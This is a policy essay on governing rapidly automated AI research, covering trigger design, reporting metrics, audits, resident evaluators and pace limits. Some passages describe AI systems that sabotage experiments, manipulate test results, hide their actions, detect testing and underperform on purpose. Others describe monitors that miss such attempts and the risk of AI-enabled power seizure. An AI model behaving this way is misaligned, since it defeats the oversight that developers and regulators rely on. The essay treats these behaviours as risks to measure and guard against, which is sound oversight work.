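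A small group could use AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI systems could take control more easily with help from people who already had some power. More capable AI might not be able to restore the balance of power later, since the same group would control it.

Opportunities to act can close because early decisions set precedents. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has lasted almost 60 years with little change. Others close because institutions are slow. During the pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because a rule requires at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Agreements between rivals also get harder once one of them leads. Before then, the United States and China might agree to share future power,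 since each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of it to a 20% chance of all of it.

This suggests that regulators can leave many technical details until later, including limits for models that don't exist yet, which AI systems may help write. But regulators need the legal authority to demand data or halt a training run before any sudden jump in progress. They also need measurements of how fast research goes while people still do much of it, because nobody can collect them afterward. Officials need practice with AI advisers too. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that procurement and privacy rules could keep politicians from using advanced AI when they need it most.

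According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to rely on AI they didn't yet trust to make AI trustworthy, so controlling AI is a poor problem to postpone by MacAskill and Moorhouse's test.

### A sceptic and a worried official

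In an example with invented figures, a rule that slows automated research costs 10 and averts a loss of 100 if an intelligence explosion happens. A sceptic puts the chance of an explosion at 2% and a worried official puts it at 30%, a plausible gap given the expert forecasts described earlier. The sceptic expects the rule to save 2, so acting now looks like a net loss of 8. The official expects it to save 30, so acting now looks like a net gain of 20.

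A conditional rule might suit both of them. The government spends 1 on preparation, such as passing a law and hiring staff. It pays the remaining 10 only if an agreed warning signal appears. When no explosion is coming, the signal still has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If p is the chance of an explosion and c is the catch rate, the share of real explosions that the signal catches in time, the expected gain is

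90pc − 0.5(1−p) − 1

The 90 is the averted loss minus the cost of the rule. The 0.5 is the expected cost of a 5% chance of paying 10 for a rule that averts no loss. The final 1 is the cost of preparation. A signal that comes too late is assumed to save nothing and cost nothing.

| Choice | Expected gain, sceptic (2%) | Expected gain, official (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −8 | 20 |
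| Conditional rule, 90% caught in time | 0.13 | 22.95 |
| Conditional rule, 40% caught in time | −0.77 | 9.45 |

With a catch rate of 90%, both the official and the sceptic prefer the conditional rule. Compared with acting now, the official avoids a loss of about 6.7 by usually leaving research alone when no explosion is coming. That outweighs the 2.7 lost in explosions the signal misses and the 1 that preparation adds. The sceptic gains very little, but enough to vote for the rule. Anyone who puts the chance of an explosion between about 1.8% and 46% should also prefer it, so a committee could adopt the rule without agreeing on the odds.

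A sudden jump would leave less time for a warning. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the sceptic would want no rule and the official would want to act now. The conditional rule would then be best only for people who put the chance between about 4% and 13%.

The rule works as a compromise only if it is very likely to catch an explosion in time. The official would rather act now if the chance of catching it is below about 79%, and the sceptic would rather do nothing if it is below about 83%. Someone has to notice the signal, an authority has to act on it, and the halt has to hold. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the overall chance is only 73%, which is too low for either the official or the sceptic to accept the rule.

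Each step has known weaknesses. Rodriguez reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, so good behaviour in a test may not be a reliable sign of safety. A government that needs a year to pass a law may act too late even if the signal is clear. If someone steals the model, a halt at one company may achieve little. Christiano's argument therefore matters even to people who would rather wait for a signal. Better security and faster legal powers would raise the catch rate, so a later conditional rule would be more useful if developers and governments used a slowdown to build both.

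The sceptic and the official might agree to have a trigger but disagree on its wording, including how sensitive the signal should be. With a 90% catch rate, the sceptic would reject the rule if the false-alarm rate rose above about 6%, while the official would still prefer the rule to acting now at a rate as high as 47%.

### Costs the example leaves out

The cost of 10 has to include any benefits that the rule delays, which could be large. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If the rule cost 30 instead, the official would expect to gain nothing from acting now but about 17 from the conditional rule. The sceptic would expect to lose 1.2 even from the conditional rule, because each false alarm would cost three times as much.

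The loss of 100 is just as debatable. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the loss from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the loss from regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last an extremely long time, since people wouldn't forget its benefits. If the loss were 10,000, even the sceptic would rather act now than wait for a signal. But this reasoning assumes the rule works. A badly designed rule might hold back the most careful companies without reducing the danger, which is the kind of early mistake the International AI Safety Report warns about.

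Governments could also abuse the power to halt research. A government that can stop one company can favour its rival, or use the threat of a halt to gain control of its systems. Suppose creating the power brought a 1% chance of abuse, with a harm of 100. This would add an expected loss of 1 to preparation, turning the sceptic's gain of 0.13 into a loss of 0.87, while the official would still expect to gain about 22. Someone who thinks an explosion is very unlikely therefore has good reason to care about who can order a halt and who can overrule them.

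The example also assumes that people decide only once. In practice they can revise their decision as evidence arrives and combine several answers to the dilemma. The sceptic and the official might both accept a cheap reporting rule now. If its data made the warning signal more reliable, people with a wider range of views could accept a conditional halt later.

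## Choosing what developers must measure and report

The sceptic and the worried official in the last section could both accept a low-cost reporting rule straight away. Almost all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also favoured transparency, though they were split on fixed limits. Other rules depend on reporting too. For example, a government can't enforce a limit on automated research without knowing how much of it a company does.

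Almost all the evidence on automated AI research now comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET wants this evidence collected more systematically, but warns that new evidence is hard to interpret and that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Regulators therefore need to know which dispute each indicator would help settle and how it could mislead them.

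### Five indicators and the disputes they bear on

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics and described the weaknesses of each. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues used that work to suggest what governments might require developers to report. Five of the proposed indicators matter most for the disputes described earlier.

The most obvious measure is the share of research that AI does. Together with records of how staff spend their time, it would test Narayanan's prediction that people will stay busy with the hard-to-define work between tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that sorts what is on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Staff may object to being watched, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from the screen.

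AI's share of a company's code can rise without research going much faster. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog noted that AI changes which work a company does. If AI writes 900 small programs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and people still write the same 100, AI's share is 90% and the gain may be small. According to a guess in a 2025 post on the same blog, quoted in a comment there, engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. Anthropic found that once Claude wrote most of its code, human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

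Near full automation, the share alone can mislead officials in the opposite direction, by understating how much research speeds up. Suppose AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. A four-point rise in AI's share from 50% to 54% makes research about 9% faster, while the same rise from 95% to 99% makes it five times as fast.

The second indicator is the pace of algorithmic progress. Evaluators measure it by how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same test score. It would help show how fast AI software is improving, and economists need it to estimate r, the returns to research effort. But some improvements work better in larger models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more computing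 power. A company that only trained bigger models could therefore appear to have found better algorithms. The measure also doesn't capture the best achievable score, which may stay the same while a mediocre score takes less computing power to reach.

A third indicator is how a developer divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Knowing this split would help settle whether a shortage of chips will stop automated research from accelerating. Whitfill and Wu had to use figures from one press report about OpenAI for every company they studied because nobody publishes the data.

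A simpler version, the share of research spending that goes on computing, is easy to report but ambiguous. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on staff, $7 billion on training and experiments, and $1 billion on running AI researchers, so computing takes 80%. Another $5 billion would raise that share to 87% whether the developer spent it on AI researchers or on a larger training run. Only the three-way split distinguishes the two cases. Even the split can mislead if companies classify the same work differently, and it is sensitive because it shows rivals where a company is investing.

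The fourth indicator is how a company uses AI in its most important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power and when to release a model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose adding a short survey to the approval process for each decision. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and how they checked its work. The answers would help show whether AI can choose research directions or only follow them, and whether people still control the process.

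Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and the survey doesn't show whether the decisions were good. A company could also publish the list of actions its AI systems may take without approval. But that list only describes the rules, and in practice a person may approve every request without reading it.

Fifth, developers would report internal incidents in which AI systems tried to sabotage experiments, manipulate test results or hide what they had done. These reports would provide evidence on whether today's cheating could grow into resistance to human control. But a company can count only the attempts it catches. Suppose its AI systems make 100 attempts in one year and its monitors catch 20. The next year, the systems make 60 attempts and better monitors catch 36. The reported number would rise by 80% even though the real number fell by 40%.

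A company can partly correct for this by testing its monitors. Staff instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed-off copy of the company's research environment, then count how often the monitors detect it. Suppose they detect 20% of attempts in the first year and 60% in the second, and the company reports 20 and 36 incidents in those years. Dividing the reported incidents by the detection rates gives the true totals of 100 and 60. The correction would fail if a system that misbehaves on its own hides its actions better than one following instructions.

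None of the five shows how much AI has sped up research. To measure that, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose experiments that give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. These experiments are expensive because they need skilled researchers, and tasks short enough for an experiment may not resemble real research.

Most of the indicators also describe automation that has already happened, and some are too sensitive to publish. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want governments to collect the figures on decisions, incidents and computing confidentially, perhaps releasing totals for the industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the most important case, a company that has automated far more of its research than the others. If AI did 20% of the research at each of four companies and 80% at a fifth company of the same size, the industry average would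 be only 32%.

### What companies publish about themselves

According to Mint, Anthropic built its R&D Automation Index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, and rating the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. On that scale, AI does large parts of a task under close direction at AL3 and "leads" at AL4, one step below full autonomy.

The 26% figure counts work at AL4. Since Anthropic put more than 90% of its work at AL3 or above, at least 64% must be at AL3, one level below. If a more generous rater moved a quarter of that work up to AL4, the figure would rise to 42% with no change in the work itself. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

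Anthropic also published figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. An outsider can't tell from these numbers whether agents rarely misbehave or the monitors miss a lot, but a sabotage test would help because it measures what monitors miss.

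Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in one sample week in July. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, since some safety research mainly takes people's time.

OpenAI's research-acceleration figures, which track how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths, are closer to a measure of ability. But OpenAI chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success. The success rate could rise because staff learn which tasks suit the agents, or stall because staff start giving them harder ones. Outsiders could avoid these problems by testing successive models on a fixed set of tasks that the company hadn't seen, although they would need new tasks once the models could do nearly all of them.

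In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of measure, which tracks how well its base models predict text. A base model is the product of the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a system learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text. The usual measure of its error is −log₂ p, averaged over a long text, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. If the probability it gives each correct word rises from one in eight to one in four, its error falls from 3 bits per word to 2.

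This measure changes smoothly as models improve, so it doesn't run out of hard questions as a test does. A company also can't improve it much by coaching a model for particular exams, provided the model hasn't already seen the text. But it misses abilities that a developer adds after the first stage of training. The reasoning models that Epoch AI credited with the recent acceleration got much of their ability from later training, so AI could improve rapidly while the base model stayed the same. It is also impossible to know in advance which new abilities a drop of a tenth of a bit will bring. The measure would be most useful if it were taken on text that someone other than OpenAI had chosen and kept secret, and used alongside tests of finished systems.

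Regulators who want to know how fast AI is progressing overall must still convert figures on staff productivity into a rate of progress, and the conversion is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which implies staff working about forty times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about five times faster would be enough. The same staff survey could therefore suggest either that a doubling is far away or that it has nearly arrived.

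A company assessing itself may understate automation to avoid regulation, overstate it to impress investors, or be wrong in good faith. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast. METR later judged that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks in its own capability index, so they score better there than on Epoch AI's independent index.

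It is also unclear what anyone should do when one of these metrics rises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the companies it examines, including Anthropic, have not proposed a level at which the metrics would trigger limits.

### What the law requires, and what escapes it

Regulators can already demand some information about internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own AI systems before or without releasing them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how companies that sign it can meet those duties. The table follows *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compares these rules as they stood in January 2026.

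| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| What regulators receive regularly | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | The same | A general description of safety procedures, with a detailed report only for models placed on the market |
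| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Duty applies throughout a model's life |

A developer could comply with all these rules without reporting any of the five indicators in full. Both state laws require it to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". If 50 engineers have used a model every day for three months, that might count as extensive use, or the company might classify it as an experiment.

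The rules are also written as if a product stays roughly the same between inspections. A company can retrain an internal system every week, connect it to new tools and let it direct other AI systems. Under both state laws the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and under the EU code it judges whether a change has undermined its earlier safety case. It could honestly call each of 50 changes minor even if together they had produced a much more capable system. The quarterly summaries limit the delay, but a system can change a lot in three months. In the worked example, software doubled about twice between months 12 and 15 and about five times between months 15 and 18.

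Kwon and Casper also warn that regulators can't check what they receive. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments rather than the underlying test results, and provide no independent way to verify them. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice problems with a public chatbot, but nobody outside the company sees an internal system. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a system worth asking about.

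New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, though they don't have to list their internal systems. California has no register, but unlike New York's act, its law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report concerns. Each state could usefully adopt the other's measure. Illinois has an audit law, and audits are the natural remedy for summaries that nobody checks. They will help here only if auditors can examine the systems a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

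Legislators could also write clearer tests for when the duties apply. Kwon and Casper describe two. A law could cover any system that does work the company relies on or that has access to sensitive infrastructure, whatever the company calls it. This test targets the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's description of the system. A law could instead cover any model that has used more than a set amount of computing power since training. Regulators could check this more easily, but the test might cover a harmless system that sorts email and miss a dangerous one that uses little computing power. A law could also apply the duties to systems that meet either test.

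### Periodic audits and resident inspectors

An outside auditor can compare a company's claims with its records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors wider access and let them rely less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

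A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who can overrule a safety team, but is poorly suited to systems that change quickly. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and an auditor who visited every June would have seen none of them until the following year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, so that the findings lapse when those conditions change. They would also add automated monitoring between periodic audits and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

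An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company full-time. Chan and colleagues give as a model the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations at least two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The inspectors have offices on site, and federal rules give them the same access as plant staff. Managers may not warn workers that an inspector is coming. Plants pay for the inspections through fees to the NRC, but they can't choose or dismiss the inspectors. The NRC also limits how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to its staff.

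Even so, inspectors can miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure, even though resident inspectors had been on the site for years. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant put off an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. An AI evaluator would have a harder job, because there is no agreed standard for how much automated research is safe, whereas engineers know how thick a reactor lid must be.

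### The access companies have granted

The deepest outside review so far was METR's at Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October. METR interviewed staff and saw data on several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on what was redacted, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an unofficial German translation of METR's report.

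McCandlish explained in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced that this review was separate from Anthropic's promise to take in embedded evaluators. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the main metrics. That access could be broad or narrow, because a company that guards its secrets well won't let every employee see everything.

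OpenAI gave outsiders narrower access when it let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, because they reviewed a single incident after the damage was done. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Both promises are voluntary, so either company could narrow or end the access, whereas a nuclear plant can't restrict its inspectors in this way.

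The main objection about independence is that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, even if no money changes hands. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under review. The waiting period could rule out or deter some of the best candidates in a field with few experts, because they have recently worked for a developer or hope to join one.

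Embedding evaluators in a company could make capture more likely. An evaluator who spends every day with the researchers will understand their work better than a visitor would, but may also come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators helps, but it replaces people just as they learn how the company works. Sending evaluators from several organisations, as Anthropic plans, gives each a reason not to overlook what another might report.

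More insiders also mean more people who could leak or steal secrets, which matters a lot if Christiano is right about theft. To reduce this risk, evaluators could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take no copies away. Deciding who should see their findings is harder. Anthropic's redactions left METR's readers to trust its judgement, but a regulator with secure facilities could read the full version without exposing the details to rivals. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving the public redacted reports and giving complete ones to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The regulator would then need staff who could interpret evidence that even METR found ambiguous.

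## Setting the triggers for action

Reporting rules give officials information but don't specify what they should do with it. A trigger sets the response in advance by tying it to a condition that people can check.

### If-then commitments

Most triggers proposed for AI follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and former philanthropist, helped develop in 2023. He explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or development until those safeguards are ready. A regulator can turn the same promise into a rule.

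Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is that a model has a tripwire capability, one that calls for extra safeguards. Here, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer must reliably keep determined users from getting such advice from the model and make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain its weights. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

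Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the experiment would involve making weapons. Evaluators instead give volunteers laboratory tasks with harmless materials, or ask the model questions about biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when tests show a model getting close to the tripwire. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

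A commitment on automated research might work as follows (the figures are invented). If a developer's AI systems can complete half of a secret set of research projects that would each take a skilled person a week, the developer may not use them to build its next model until its monitors catch 90% of planted sabotage attempts. Someone who doubts that AI will ever reach that threshold can accept this commitment, because they would expect it to require little beyond running the tests.

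Karnofsky calls this work "experimenting and prototyping". He doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He also thinks commitments work better for sudden catastrophes than for harms that build up through many small incidents. He accepts that early promises may need an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a less careful rival is about to overtake it.

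### Four things a trigger can measure

Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A trigger based on training computation can give the earliest warning, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of words or word pieces in the training text, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion word pieces would need 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold.

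But computing power is a poor guide to ability when software improves quickly. At the rate of software progress that Chan and colleagues assume, a developer could match today's 10^25-operation model after 18 months with a sixteenth of the operations. On the accelerating path in the earlier worked example, it would need about 1/1,900 of them. In a software-driven explosion, models could become far more capable without any larger training runs. Developers can also stay under the threshold by using more computing power when a model answers questions instead of when they train it. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, but only after it notices the problem.

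A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would attach much harsher consequences to the same threshold. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the bill would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. The threshold may be good enough for deciding who must file reports, but using it to trigger a pause would restrict many models that few people consider dangerous.

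A trigger based on tested capability tracks the danger more closely and works whatever caused the improvement, as long as the tests are hard enough. The warning comes later, because evaluators need at least a partly trained model to test. This trigger is also easier to game. A model that seems incapable may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools, so evaluators have to work hard to bring out its best performance, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason not to. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and might deliberately underperform.

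Pace is the most direct sign of an explosion. In the worked example, it was a clearer warning sign at month 9 than the level of capability. A pace trigger would also catch a software-driven explosion, since it measures acceleration whatever the cause. But a change in pace is hard to prove. If a law took effect when a developer's models improved at twice the earlier rate, METR's estimates for Anthropic would have fallen above or below that threshold depending on the method, so the company and a regulator could each have defended the number they preferred. A company could also choose a baseline period that made the acceleration look smaller, or keep its best model out of the comparison.

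Incidents usually give warning later than other triggers, but using them doesn't require anyone to predict which capability will cause trouble. Their usefulness depends largely on how serious an incident must be to trigger action. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* describes a draft law that Anthropic showed to legislators, which defines a catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. If a law waited for harm on that scale, an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would trigger action only if it caused more than $1 billion of damage. A law that counted near misses would trigger action sooner, but it would give companies a stronger reason not to look for them. During an intelligence explosion, a developer might also build several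 new generations of AI before investigators had explained the incident.

| Trigger | How early it warns | How someone could game it | If progress comes from software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Stay just below the line and use more computing power later | Fails, because better models need no larger training runs |
| Tested capability | Once there is a model to test | Test half-heartedly, or choose easy tests | Works until the tests run out of hard tasks |
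| Pace of progress | After several models, but possibly before their abilities look unusual | Pick a convenient baseline or withhold a model | Works best, if the data are good enough |
| Incidents | After harm or a near miss | Look less hard, or keep quiet | Works, but perhaps several generations late |

### Capping the pace

A regulator could also limit how much capabilities increase within a given period, an option Chan and colleagues suggest governments consider. For example, a law might let a developer's software improve at most fourfold in six months. With a doubling every 4.5 months, the software improves about 2.5 times in that period, so the cap would have no effect until the doubling time fell below three months.

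In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead proposes a "speed limit" based on waiting. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, during which staff may still use a new model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

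A wait of this kind would slow progress much more in an explosion than it would now. If each generation takes three months to train, a company can go through four generations a year with no wait, about three and a half with a 14-day wait and two with a 90-day wait. If training shrank to a week, those figures would be 52, 17 and fewer than four. A compulsory wait also keeps Ord's generation time from shrinking towards zero, which rules out infinite growth by a fixed date.

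The wait doesn't limit how large each improvement is, though, and companies could exploit its wording. If it applied only to models that were "much more capable", a developer could make ten improvements of about 7% each, which together double a model's ability, and claim that none of them counted. The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, objects that Anthropic draws the line between safety research and capability research for itself. Work on making a model follow instructions, for example, could count as either. Embedded evaluators with access to a company's records could check how it applied the exemption.

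Others consider the whole approach too weak. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Lifland argues for a slowdown of many years, which implies that a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would be far too short.

### The specification problem

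Every kind of trigger faces a difficulty that Field and colleagues call the specification problem, which researchers raised in their interviews. As one researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

In a statement agreed in Beijing in 2024, scientists wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That describes the worry well, but a regulator could hardly enforce it. One interviewee pointed out that even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, optimises software. A strict reading might therefore ban routine programming, while a loose one would let an engineer comply by clicking "approve" a thousand times a day.

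A trigger such as a score of 90% on a named test is much easier to enforce than a vague one. But developers would know exactly what to avoid, and a model that scored 89% might be just as dangerous. Some rules that look exact also depend on judgement. If the trigger is 50 injuries, anyone can count them after a disaster, but an official who wants to act beforehand has to predict whether a model will cause them, which is what the experts disagree about.

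Several interviewees doubted that anyone could choose the right threshold in advance. One said that a threshold set too early could hold back beneficial work, and one set too late would be useless. Another expected today's thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that companies should act on a threshold they could have set in 2020. If they had promised then to pause when AI showed what looked like deception, they would have to pause now, because models have since done this. A sceptic could answer that this threshold was in the wrong place, since AI crossed it without catastrophe. Both readings fit the history, because crossing a warning threshold shows only that the danger may be closer.

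Vague lines are also a problem because they leave more to officials' discretion. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, wants any trigger for shutting down a model to be as clear-cut as possible and the government to defend the shutdown before a judge. Otherwise a president could use a safety law against a company whose products he disliked. One of Field's interviewees called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is roughly the argument for accepting a crude rule.

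Combining several crude triggers makes up for some of their individual faults. Suppose each of three triggers goes off in 70% of explosions and in 10% of cases where none is coming, and that their errors are independent. At least one would go off in 97% of explosions and 27% of the other cases. At least two would go off in 78% of explosions but only 3% of the other cases. A regulator could therefore send inspectors when any one trigger goes off, and order a halt only when at least two do.

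This helps much less if the triggers fail for the same reason. A company that tests half-heartedly may also overlook incidents, and an explosion in AI progress driven by software would make the computing trigger useless just when the others were most needed. The best combination would use separate sources, such as tests by outsiders, records from data centres and reports from staff.

Another answer is to use a crude threshold only to shift the burden of proof to the developer. A developer that crosses it must show that its system is safe enough before continuing, and a model that proves harmless can be cleared. Regulators can set such a threshold lower, because a false alarm leads to a review instead of a cancelled project. The EU's computing threshold already works a little like this, since a developer can present evidence that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

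The standard of proof matters more than the capability threshold itself. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model. A law that required such proof would amount to a ban, while one that accepted a company's own assurance would change little. Legislators could require something in between, such as outside testers failing to elicit the dangerous behaviour after a set amount of effort.

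### How far below the danger to draw the line

Even a perfect test helps little if the response comes too late. A regulator can estimate the safety margin it needs by asking how far AI capability could rise before safeguards take effect.

Suppose capability doubles every d months and serious harm becomes possible at level L. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger just after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, i months later, and the response takes another s months. By then capability has doubled (i + s)/d times. To keep it from passing L, the trigger must be no higher than

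L × 2^(−(i + s)/d)

If tests are six months apart, a response takes three months, and capability doubles every four months, capability can double 2.25 times in the nine months before anyone stops it. The trigger must therefore be about L/4.8. If capability doubles every month, it can double nine times, and the trigger must be L/512.

| Testing and response | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
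|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 6 months, respond in 3 | 4.8 times below L | 23 times | 512 times |
| Test every 3 months, respond in 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Test every month, respond in 2 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

METR's time horizon measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. If the danger began at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, a trigger 4.8 times lower would be at 33 hours. A trigger 512 times lower would be at 19 minutes, which AI systems had passed by early 2025. A regulator using that margin would have had to act long before most people saw any reason to.

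An official can't solve this by choosing the larger margin just in case, because a trigger 512 times below L would go off three years early if progress stayed at one doubling every four months. But the smaller, 4.8-fold margin would give only 2.25 months of warning if the doubling time fell to one month. The response takes three months, so safeguards would be late even if somebody noticed at once.

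The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but in an explosion the doubling time shrinks. At month 9 of the worked example, software is doubling about every 2.7 months. Someone who used that figure to plan for the next nine months would leave a tenfold margin. In the model, software improves more than 350-fold over that period, though the model may not be reliable that far ahead.

Developers should therefore test after a set amount of progress rather than a set number of months. If they test each time capability rises by half a doubling, i/d in the formula is 0.5 however fast progress is. With a three-month response and a one-month doubling time, the margin falls from 512 times to about 11 times. A one-month response would cut it to 2.8 times.

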